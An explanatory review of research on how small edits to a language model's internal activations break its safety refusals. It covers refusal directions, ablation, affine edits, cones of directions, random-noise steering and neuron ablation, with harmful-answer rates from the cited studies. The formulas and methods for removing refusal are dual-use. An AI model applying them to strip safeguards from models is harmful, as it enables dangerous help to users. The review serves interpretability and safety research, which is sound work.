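# Minimal activation perturbations that break refusal: is refusal a wall or a filter?

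## Refusal inside a language model, and the two pictures of it

Chat assistants usually decline when a user asks for help with something dangerous. Developers train large language models to do this. These refusals are easy to observe, but their mechanism inside the model is harder to establish. One line of research alters a few of the numbers that a model computes while it reads a request, and records how small an alteration turns the refusal into some other reply. The smallest alteration that does so, under a stated measure of size, is a minimal perturbation.

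The measurements bear on a dispute about safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse. In one picture, safety training puts a barrier in front of a model that is otherwise as likely to comply as before. In the other, it adds a signal that suppresses the model's tendency to comply while the model computes its answer. The difference matters in practice because getting past a barrier exposes the whole unprotected model, whereas weakening a suppressing signal may leave some tendency to refuse.

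### From a prompt to a first token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Any number or vector computed along the way is called an activation.

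A layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the standard equations, which leave out some rescaling steps:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + FFN(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part, Attn, consists of attention heads. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each earlier position a weight, and copies a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position. This is how the word "explosive" early in a prompt can affect the position where the answer begins.

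The feed-forward part (FFN) works on one position at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights. Each hidden unit is an FFN neuron. It reads the stream, computes an activation, and adds a fixed vector (its column of W₂) to the stream, scaled by that activation. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model often used in this research, has 36 layers and 350,208 neurons, or 9,728 per layer.

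Because each part only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can delete one term and see how the output changes. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws a token with probabilities that rise exponentially with the logits.

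Refusals tend to open with tokens such as "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, use this to compress the decision into a single number, the logit gap:

F = (mean logit of refusal openers) − (mean logit of compliance openers)

F is a linear function of the last hidden vector, F = d·h(L) + b, where d is a fixed direction determined by the model's weights and the two chosen token lists. A positive F predicts refusal and a negative F predicts compliance. The sign of F matched the text that models went on to generate on 94 to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families. F is therefore a good proxy for how a normal reply opens, but a much weaker one for whether the rest of the reply would help anyone do harm.

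### What each stage of training asks for

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes dangerous instructions as well as people warning against them or refusing to give them, so the resulting "base" model can continue a prompt either way.

Instruction tuning then trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, until it treats a prompt as something to respond to. Safety training usually happens during or after this stage, and the resulting chat model complies with benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

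In the simplest form of safety training, which is supervised, developers collect harmful queries, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights to make the refusal more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that, as a side effect, the model learns to react to whatever cues the harmful queries share, including harmless phrases, and then also refuses innocent requests that contain those cues.

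Two other methods use comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, a second model learns from those judgements to score answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model. It changes the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and it measures both gains against a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far the new model drifts from it.

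All of these methods grade text. None specifies which neurons or heads should produce a refusal, or whether the old tendency to comply should remain in the model, so the question needs experiments. The answer may also differ between methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with supervised examples, with examples that included reasoning about the safety decision, and with a preference method called ORPO. They found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the models computed refusal.

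### Changing the prompt, the weights or the activations

A researcher can try to break a refusal by changing the prompt. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it alters nearly every downstream activation, so it is hard to tell which of those changes broke the refusal.

Changing the weights alters the model for all future prompts, and further training can change a very large number of weights at once. Activations exist only while the model processes one text, so an experimenter can change one without altering the rest of the model. Experimenters usually set a component to zero (ablation), add a vector to the residual stream (steering), or replace an activation with its value from another prompt (activation patching). Some changes to weights are equivalent to changes to activations. For example, Liu and colleagues ablate a neuron by zeroing the column of weights through which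 it writes, which has the same effect as holding its activation at zero.

Prompt changes and activation changes may also act differently. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model examples in a prompt as evidence that accumulates, and a steering vector as a shift in the model's starting odds that is the same whatever the prompt contains (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*).

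An experimenter has to run the network to overwrite a vector in the middle of it. Commercial services return only text and sometimes a few token probabilities, so outside researchers work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Almost everything known about minimal perturbations of refusal therefore concerns families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi, mostly at sizes well below those of the leading commercial systems. Developers of closed models could run the same experiments, but without such results, applying the findings to closed models is an extrapolation.

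### Barrier, suppression and removal

To distinguish the two pictures, let c(x) be the strength of the model's tendency to comply with request x, and let s(x) be the contribution of whatever safety training added.

On the barrier view, safety training leaves c(x) unchanged and adds s(x), a separate stop that is either on or off. When the stop is on, the model refuses however large c(x) is. Disabling the stop restores the original behaviour in full.

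On the suppression view, a refusal signal s(x) competes with the model's tendency to comply, c(x), roughly as F(x) = s(x) − c(x). The signal varies by degree with the content of the request and builds up over several layers while the model computes its answer. The model refuses when s(x) exceeds c(x), whether by a wide or a narrow margin. Weakening the signal restores the tendency to comply only by as much as the signal has weakened.

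Both views assume that the tendency to comply survives safety training. The third possibility, removal, is that training eliminates this tendency. If c(x) has vanished for harmful requests, deleting s(x) completely will still not produce competent help, because the model can no longer provide it.

According to the technical safeguards update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as assisting with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Nobody can be sure of catching every harmful document in such a large corpus.

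*The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, offers some evidence that ordinary safety training does not remove knowledge. In OLMo-32B, refusals rose at each stage from the base model through supervised tuning and DPO to the final version, while accuracy on the questions the model did answer also improved. The paper interprets this as training blocking access to knowledge rather than erasing it. That is plausible, but accuracy on answered questions does not measure what the model still knows about the questions it refused, and cultural questions differ from requests for dangerous help.

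Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, count a model as having a capability if a linear readout from any layer recovers the right answers, whatever the model outputs. By that standard, showing that a capability has been removed requires showing that linear readouts fail at every layer, not just that the model no longer outputs the right answers.

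### Wrappers, gates, templates and paint

"Wall" and "filter" are informal labels for the barrier and suppression views. The research literature uses other terms, which do not divide neatly between the two views.

The term "wrapper" comes from Jain and colleagues, who studied small synthetic tasks. In one task, a model that already counts how often a certain token occurs is trained further to count a different token. In the training data the second count always exceeds the first by a constant q, so the model can keep its old counting procedure and add a small final step, the wrapper, that adds q. Jain and colleagues describe three things further training could do to an unwanted capability: transform it minimally (for instance by negating it), delete it, or amplify another capability in its place. Deletion removes the capability, while a minimal transformation could act as a wall or a filter.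 Amplification is easy to overlook, but a base model's training data contains many refusals, so safety training might mostly strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) uses "gate" to mean something weaker than a barrier. The gate is an attention head in the middle layers that acts as "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism", and later "amplifier" heads strengthen its signal on the way to the output. A related study of political censorship in four models, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), divides aligned behaviour into detecting a concept, routing it through a learned policy, and generating the output. Routing in this sense is compatible with refusal being either a wall or a filter.

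Liu and colleagues describe a "thin template layer over robust safety", where the template is the stock wording a model uses to decline. Like Frank, they use the terms "gatekeepers" and "amplifiers", but for different parts of the model. Theirs are FFN neurons, and they classify the amplifiers as suppressing compliance.

Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, where Liu and his co-authors work, comes closest to describing a literal wall in a post about that research. It asks whether safety is "a thick perimeter or a thin layer of paint" and compares relying only on the template layer to relying on a single perimeter firewall. Unit 42's conclusion that refusal does not come from a robust, distributed defence goes further than the paper, which reports that disabling 50 neurons changed the form of most replies but produced almost no harmful help.

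"Shallow alignment", a phrase in the title of Nguyen and colleagues' paper, is a similar metaphor. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, covers accounts in which safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its underlying representations. It classes them as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not settled explanations, which is a fair description of all these metaphors.

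### Four tests

The pictures do make different predictions, and an experimenter can check them.

| Test | Barrier ("wall") | Suppression ("filter") | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is refusal located? | In a few parts that the rest of the model can run without | Across many parts, mixed in with the processing of the request | No part is holding back a tendency to help |
| How does it fade as the perturbation grows? | Hardly at all, then completely | By degrees | The refusal wording may fade, but help does not appear |
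| What does the model do once refusal is gone? | Gives full, competent help | Gives a mixture of warnings, hedging and partial help | Gives vague, wrong or empty answers |
| Did the machinery exist before safety training? | No, training added the stop | Possibly, in a weaker form | The ability to help existed and training destroyed it, unless filtered data prevented it from forming |

Location seems the easiest of these to test, but "few" and "many" depend on what one counts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction for refusal in the residual stream of each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it prevented the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Every layer writes to the residual stream, so components in many places may contribute to that one direction.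 Barez and colleagues add that a direction can steer refusal without being its only representation, or a complete one.

The opposite error is also possible. By Frank's measure, the gate he identified in Qwen3-8B accounts for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output, so a search that ranked components by that contribution alone would have missed it.

How the model behaves once it stops refusing is better evidence for distinguishing the two pictures, but someone has to read the replies, because an answer with no refusal phrase may still be a lecture about the law. A large enough perturbation also damages the model in general, which produces the same vague or broken answers that removal predicts. Competent answers to harmless questions under the same perturbation would help rule out general damage.

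The natural way to check whether refusal uses earlier machinery is to look at the base model, and Liu and colleagues report that one base model already leaned weakly towards refusal. Earlier machinery does not refute the barrier view outright, since training could build a new barrier from it, but it does count against the simplest version of that view, in which everything that produces refusal is new.

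### Why an abrupt flip proves little

The way refusal fades is the weakest of the four tests, because choosing a token itself involves a threshold. Suppose an experimenter steadily pushes the last hidden vector in a direction that lowers the logit gap F. Because F is linear in that vector, it falls at a constant rate. Under greedy decoding, however, the first token stays the same until another token's logit overtakes it. An observer who records only "refused" or "did not refuse" therefore sees an abrupt change even though F fell steadily.

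Sampling makes the step only slightly less abrupt. If only two tokens were in contention, the chance of choosing the refusing one would be 1/(1 + e^(−F)), where F is its logit minus the other's. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of about 16 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lowering F from 16 to 4 covers three quarters of the distance to zero but still leaves a 98% chance of refusal. Lowering it another eight units, to −4, reduces that chance to 2%.

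Theory and experiment on other behaviours agree with this arithmetic. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, that steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, where M(z) is a fixed quantity for that token. Bigelow and colleagues tested the relation on yes/no questions about personality traits, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted

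log odds of the trait = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the size of the steering vector, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the steering strength above). Predictions for data left out of the fit correlated with the model's measured probabilities at 0.98. A smooth change in m thus produced an S-shaped change in behaviour, and near the crossing point a slight extra push had a large effect. The relation broke down for very large vectors, and in some models, among them Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at all. These experiments did not involve refusal, but the step from log odds to a choice between answers is the same.

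Studies should therefore report the gap as well as the flips. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an ablation that cut the average gap by about half flipped 12 of 14 refusals. Judged by the flips alone, refusal seems to have been switched off, but the gap suggests that its signal was only weakened by about half. A gap that stayed flat and then collapsed as the perturbation grew would be better evidence for a barrier. It still would not be proof if the perturbation entered at an early layer, because the attention weights and FFN neurons in later layers respond nonlinearly and can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one.

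## Searching for the smallest change along a direction

In the last layer of a model, simple geometry gives the smallest change that cancels a refusal. The logit gap there is F = d·h + b, where h is the final hidden vector. Adding a vector δ to h changes the gap by d·δ, so δ brings the gap to zero if d·δ = −F. Many vectors satisfy this equation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, however, the size of d·δ never exceeds ‖d‖‖δ‖ (double bars denote ordinary length), so no solution is shorter than |F|/‖d‖. The solution that points straight along d has exactly that length:

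δ = −F d/‖d‖², with ‖δ‖ = |F|/‖d‖

Any push beyond this point makes the gap negative.

For example, in two dimensions, let d = (3, 4), which has length 5, and h = (2, 1), so that d·h = 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. With b = 0, the gap is 10 and the shortest change is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 10/5 = 2.

Many experiments instead remove the whole component of h along a direction, which is called directional ablation. In this example the component along d is (1.2, 1.6), so removing it is the same as making the shortest change. Ablation always sets d·h to zero, which leaves a gap of b, so the two changes match only when b is zero.

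| b | Gap F | Length of the shortest change | Distance h moves under ablation | Gap left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −5 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Ablation moves h twice as far as necessary when b = −5, but not far enough when b = 5, so in the second case the model still refuses. An experimenter who saw only the second result might conclude that d has little to do with refusal, even though d accounts for two thirds of the gap.

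### What "smallest" leaves open

The smallest change depends on how one measures size. Under ordinary length, it is spread over the coordinates in proportion to d. If size is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change alters only the coordinate where d is largest, and lowering the second coordinate by 2.5 closes the gap of 10. If size is the largest change to any one coordinate, the smallest change lowers both by 10/7, or about 1.43. If size is the number of coordinates changed, changing either one is enough. Searches for small sets of neurons use this last kind of measure, so a drastic change to a few components still counts as small.

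A fair comparison also expresses the length of a change as a fraction of the usual activation length at that layer, because activations are typically longer in some layers than in others. Token position matters too. If an experimenter edits only the final position, attention heads in later layers can still copy unedited information from earlier positions. Editing every position at every layer prevents this, but this seemingly single change then consists of thousands of separate subtractions.

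The size of the smallest change also depends on the success criterion. F = 0 only means that two lists of tokens have equal average scores. Removing every refusal phrase from the reply usually takes a larger change, and obtaining harmful compliance a larger one still, so the smallest change that meets one criterion may be well short of what the next requires.

Before the last layer, the formula is only a local approximation. The gap is then a nonlinear function of the activation, and its gradient g replaces d, so that F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + g·δ. The estimate −Fg/‖g‖² is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant along the way. Suppose that later layers produce a gap equal to d·h or 4, whichever is larger, with d = (3, 4). At h = (2, 1) the gap is 10 and the gradient is d, so the formula predicts a flip after a move of length 2. But the gap stops falling at 4, after a move of 1.2, and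 moving further in the same direction doesn't lower it. A backup mechanism that took over when the main refusal signal weakened would have this effect. Taking short steps and recomputing the gradient each time improves the estimate, but the search may find a crossing point that isn't the nearest one, or get stuck before reaching any.

### Finding a refusal direction from averages

The best-known refusal direction does not come from this formula. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues derived it from average activations. They ran 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the template tokens that come between the user's instruction and the model's answer. For each layer and position they then computed a difference in means:

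r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The direction of r separates the two groups, and its length is the distance between their centres.

This gave one candidate for each combination of layer and position. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and a score closely related to the logit gap, namely the log odds that the reply would open with a typical refusal token. They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions:

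- Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless instructions above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged (an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, below 0.1).
- It could not come from the last fifth of the layers.

The search by Arditi and colleagues differs from the distance formula because it minimises the number of dimensions involved rather than the distance the activations move. They also restricted the layers because they wanted a direction more general than a single token. Close to the output, preventing the model from writing the word "I" is an easy way to stop a refusal, and d is a direction of this kind.

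Two interventions use the chosen vector r. Ablation replaces each activation h with h − r̂(r̂·h), where r̂ is r rescaled to length one. This is done at every layer and token position so that no later component can write the direction back into the residual stream. Addition replaces h with h + r at every token position, but only in the layer that r came from.

On the validation instructions, ablation brought the average log odds of a refusal opening below zero in all 13 models, from −4.2 in Qwen 72B (a probability of about 1.4%) to −14.4 in Gemma 2B. The results of addition were less uniform. On harmless instructions, the average reached 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13, close to even odds, in Llama-3 70B.

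Arditi and colleagues then generated full replies to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and gave each reply two scores. The refusal score was 1 if a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared anywhere in the reply. The safety score was 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified the reply as safe. The unmodified models scored high on both, and ablation lowered both scores.

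Arditi and colleagues also tested 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and used its classifier to judge the replies. For this test they edited the weights so that no component could write along r̂, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

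| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further analysis suggested that the prompts' wording did not fully explain the difference, and that the two model families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

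The Llama-2 figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. If it did, a paragraph of guidelines should not have prevented most of the harmful answers after that direction was removed. The guidelines may produce a refusal signal along other directions, or the model may follow them as it would any other instruction, without relying on the mechanism that safety training added.

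The intervention had little effect on the models' capabilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The small changes overall make general damage an unlikely explanation for the loss of refusal.

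There is also some evidence that the direction is active when nobody edits activations, though it comes from one string of text in one model, Qwen 1.8B. Appending the string to a prompt defeated refusal and reduced activity along the direction to roughly the level seen on harmless instructions, whereas appending random strings of the same length did not. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to extract such a direction. They add that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, and later experiments examined this distinction.

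### When zero is the wrong target

Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, which removes refusal only if zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it often does not. Typical activations lie far from the origin, so even a harmless prompt can have a large component along r. A linear function has no constant term, whereas an affine function may have one, like b in the logit gap. Marshall and his co-authors therefore measure refusal from a reference point m, the mean activation on harmless prompts, and edit activations as follows:

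h′ = h − P(h) + P(m) + αr

Here P projects a vector onto r, which is again the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Setting α = 0 gives every prompt the average harmless amount of r, and setting α = 1 gives it the average harmful amount.

In the example with b = 5, suppose that harmless prompts have an average d·h of −10, which gives a gap of −5. Plain ablation stops at d·h = 0 and leaves a gap of 5. The corrected edit continues to −10 and flips the reply. It is more dependable than ablation but not minimal, because it moves h by 4 and the shortest change that would flip the reply is 3.

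Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, applying it to all tokens at one layer near the middle. Editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or produced nonsense. In Llama 3 8B, the outcome depended much more on α, and less on the prompt, than when they simply added αr. Even so, they had to overshoot somewhat, setting α to about −0.5 or 1.5, before the model responded to harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way.

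The clearest case for the correction is a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Plain ablation made this model produce gibberish, while the corrected edit gave coherent text. After inspecting the activations, Marshall and colleagues concluded that setting the component to zero was too strong a change for this model.

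These results are consistent with the claim that one direction controls refusal, since the corrected edit also works along a single direction. But if a model still refuses after ablation, that is weak evidence of a second barrier until someone has checked whether zero was a sensible target for the activation's component along that direction. The need to overshoot suggests that the edit misses part of the signal, although a more sophisticated linear erasure method did not help in preliminary tests and often made the results worse.

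### A cone of directions

Averaging finds a direction along which two sets of prompts differ, but that difference may include topic and vocabulary as well as whatever controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a direction by gradient descent. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals at once: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They used the difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies, so the search partly depended on the older method.

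Ablating the optimised direction elicited harmful answers about as often as ablating the difference in means, and subtracting it at a single layer worked better on average than subtracting the difference in means. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the optimised direction. Some of the capability loss from ablation seems to come from extracting the direction imprecisely, not from the loss of refusal itself.

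Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for several directions at once. They optimised a set of perpendicular vectors so that every combination with non-negative weights would also control refusal. These combinations form a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions.

A cone does not by itself imply several mechanisms. The two-coordinate example with b = 0 has only one readout, yet subtracting enough of either (1, 0) or (0, 1) closes the gap. Ablation is a stricter test but has a similar weakness. If b = −7, the gap is 3. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the gap −3, and setting the second to zero makes it −1. Ablating either of these perpendicular directions therefore breaks the refusal, because neither contribution exceeds the threshold alone.

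Perpendicular directions can still interact, since ablating one in an early layer may change how strongly later layers express the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected throughout the model. They found several refusal directions that met it and concluded that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

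That conclusion leaves open how the mechanisms combine. To the extent that ablating any one direction breaks refusal, the result fits better with the suppression view, in which each direction contributes part of the decision to refuse, than with the view that each is a complete barrier. If each were a complete barrier, the others would still make the model refuse after one was ablated.

### Different kinds of refusal

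Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered these cases as well as hate speech, crime, professional advice and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B the typical value was between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

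Adding the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set contained 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. By design, the unmodified models refused 50% of each half. Whichever direction Joad and colleagues used, strong steering made Gemma refuse 92 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100% of those it should answer. The refusals differed in style. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

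At these strengths nearly every reply is a refusal, so similar rates are not very informative. Joad and colleagues also report the same trade-off at weaker settings, which is better evidence. The one clear exception was in Qwen-7B, where the direction from incomplete requests left both refusal rates close to 50%.

The ablation results separated the directions more clearly. Joad and colleagues measured the share of previously refused harmful prompts that stopped drawing a refusal.

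| Ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 directions | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

They infer that the kinds of refusal share a core but that each also has components of its own. An analysis with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features, supported this account.

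But the mixed direction is also a single direction, and removing it broke most refusals, so the result agrees with Arditi and colleagues more than the title suggests. The low figures for individual directions are harder to explain. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one safety direction nearly eliminated refusal in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, two of the same models. Joad and colleagues also state that removing their general safety direction suppressed safety-related refusals, yet in the pooled test this flipped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. They estimated each direction from 32 prompts per class, compared with 128 for Arditi and colleagues, so noisy estimates may explain part of the discrepancy.

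### Redundancy across layers

When an experimenter ablates a direction in only one layer, components in later layers can write it again. Ablating it in every layer prevents this, but then the experimenter cannot tell from the same experiment how many components were producing the signal.

In an informal replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating each layer's own difference-in-means direction worked about as well when the experimenter skipped the layer whose direction was most effective. This shows that no single layer is indispensable, but not that several layers hold separate copies of the signal, because whatever the skipped layer leaves in the residual stream passes to the next layer, where ablation removes most of it if the two layers' directions are similar.

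Backup mechanisms would be stronger evidence. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier refusal features. Such features could stop the gap from falling below a certain level, as in the example where it stopped at 4. They would also make the local formula underestimate the change needed, because a gradient computed in the unmodified model does not reflect components that are still inactive.

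Model families may also differ here. In informal tests on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, no single direction broke more than about a fifth of refusals. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ablating directions from four neighbouring layers together worked better. These tests covered few models and relied on automated judgements of the replies, but they are a reason not to assume that every model has a single dominant direction.

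### What a random push does

Whether a change counts as small depends partly on what a random change of the same length would do. A step of length s in a random direction changes a linear gap by s‖d‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and d. In D dimensions, cos θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√D. In Llama-3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64. So a random step typically has to be about 64 times as long as the best step to close the same gap, and half of all random steps widen it.

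The values of cos θ closely follow a bell curve, which gives a rough expected success rate for random steps. About 16% of steps 64 times as long as the shortest change should flip the refusal, and about 2% of steps 32 times as long should.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added one fixed random vector to every ordinary token at a single layer, in models from several families. The vector was between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation at that layer. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe. Across 1,000 random vectors and 100 harmful requests, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 17% of the time when the vectors were twice the average length, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 10% of the time when they were 1.5 times the average.

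That version's abstract gives a range of 2 to 27%, up from zero without steering. A later abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* lowers the range to 1 to 13%. It also describes the risk from interpretable features as comparable to the risk from random directions, whereas the earlier version put the risk from interpretable features 2 to 4% higher.

Most of these steps are at least as long as the activation. If the gap were linear, a 17% success rate at twice the average length would imply that the shortest effective change is about 3% of the average length. This is only a rough estimate, because the gap varies between prompts and a linear approximation is unlikely to hold over such long steps. The experiments show nonlinear effects. Success did not rise steadily with length, because the longest steps made replies incoherent. Random steps also did much less in late layers, where the linear formula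 is most accurate, than in early or middle ones, so much of their effect probably comes from disturbing later processing rather than from chance overlap with d.

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025) used a different kind of noise, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate in every layer on each pass through the model. In a layer with D dimensions, this noise has a typical length of σ√D, or 64σ when D is 4,096, but its typical component along any one direction is only σ. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, with no consistent relation to model size. In the first Gemma generation, the 7B model was less robust than the 2B model, while the newer Gemma-2 27B was much more robust.

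Shahani and Scheutz chose σ separately for each model. They started with values such as 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, then narrowed the range to levels that changed the score but left the text coherent. Their results therefore show that noise can lower refusal while the text stays coherent, but they don't establish the smallest amount of noise needed. Because σ is an absolute number, comparing it with the relative step lengths of Korznikov and colleagues would also require knowing the norms of the activations.

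The study's evidence that reasoning survives noise comes from a different model than the ones that lost their refusals. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 4 of 15 competition problems without noise and an average of 4.2 with σ = 0.005, but only 0.8 with σ = 0.008. Even without noise, this model gave harmful answers to 71% of the harmful prompts. The results therefore don't show that noise removes refusal while sparing other abilities in the same model.

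Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5 went straight from coherent refusals to empty or incoherent output as the noise increased. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its additional reinforcement learning may have embedded refusal more deeply, but testing this would require experiments that vary the training. Korznikov and colleagues, however, obtained harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B using fixed random vectors. A fixed vector pushes every token the same way, while independent noise partly cancels out, so the model's apparent robustness may be specific to independent noise.

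Overlap with the refusal direction explains some of the variation between steering vectors. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, steered towards behaviours unrelated to refusal and tested with simple jailbreak prompts. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, and the effect correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction. A linear gap would produce effects of both signs, since a steering vector can point partly along d or partly against it.

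However, a single linear gap does not explain which prompts fail. If there were only one readout, a vector that broke refusal on one prompt would also break it on every prompt with a smaller gap. Korznikov and colleagues found instead that interpretable features that broke refusal on one prompt generalised poorly to others. Long steps must therefore also interfere with something that varies between requests, such as how the model represents the request's content before it computes whether to refuse.

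## Searching for the smallest set of neurons or features

The searches described so far measured a change by its length or by the number of directions it removed. Neither measure identifies the parts of the model that produce a refusal, because shifting the activations along a direction usually alters every coordinate of the residual stream a little. Other researchers switch off individual FFN neurons, learned features or the outputs of whole blocks, and look for the smallest set that breaks the refusal.

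If neurons contributed independently, finding the smallest set would be easy. The logit gap would be F = b + Σcₙaₙ, where cₙaₙ is the contribution of neuron n and b covers everything else. Setting a neuron to zero would lower the gap by cₙaₙ, so an experimenter could zero neurons from the largest contribution to the smallest and stop once the gap turned negative. With contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and b = −3, the gap starts at 7. Zeroing the first neuron lowers it to 2 and zeroing the second lowers it to −1, so the smallest set has two neurons.

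In a real network, removing one neuron can change the activations of neurons in later layers, so a neuron's contribution is not fixed. Testing every set is infeasible because the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B can form more than 10²¹² sets of 50. Researchers therefore rank neurons with a formula that takes little compute, or discard parts step by step. In their papers, "smallest" means the smallest set their procedure found.

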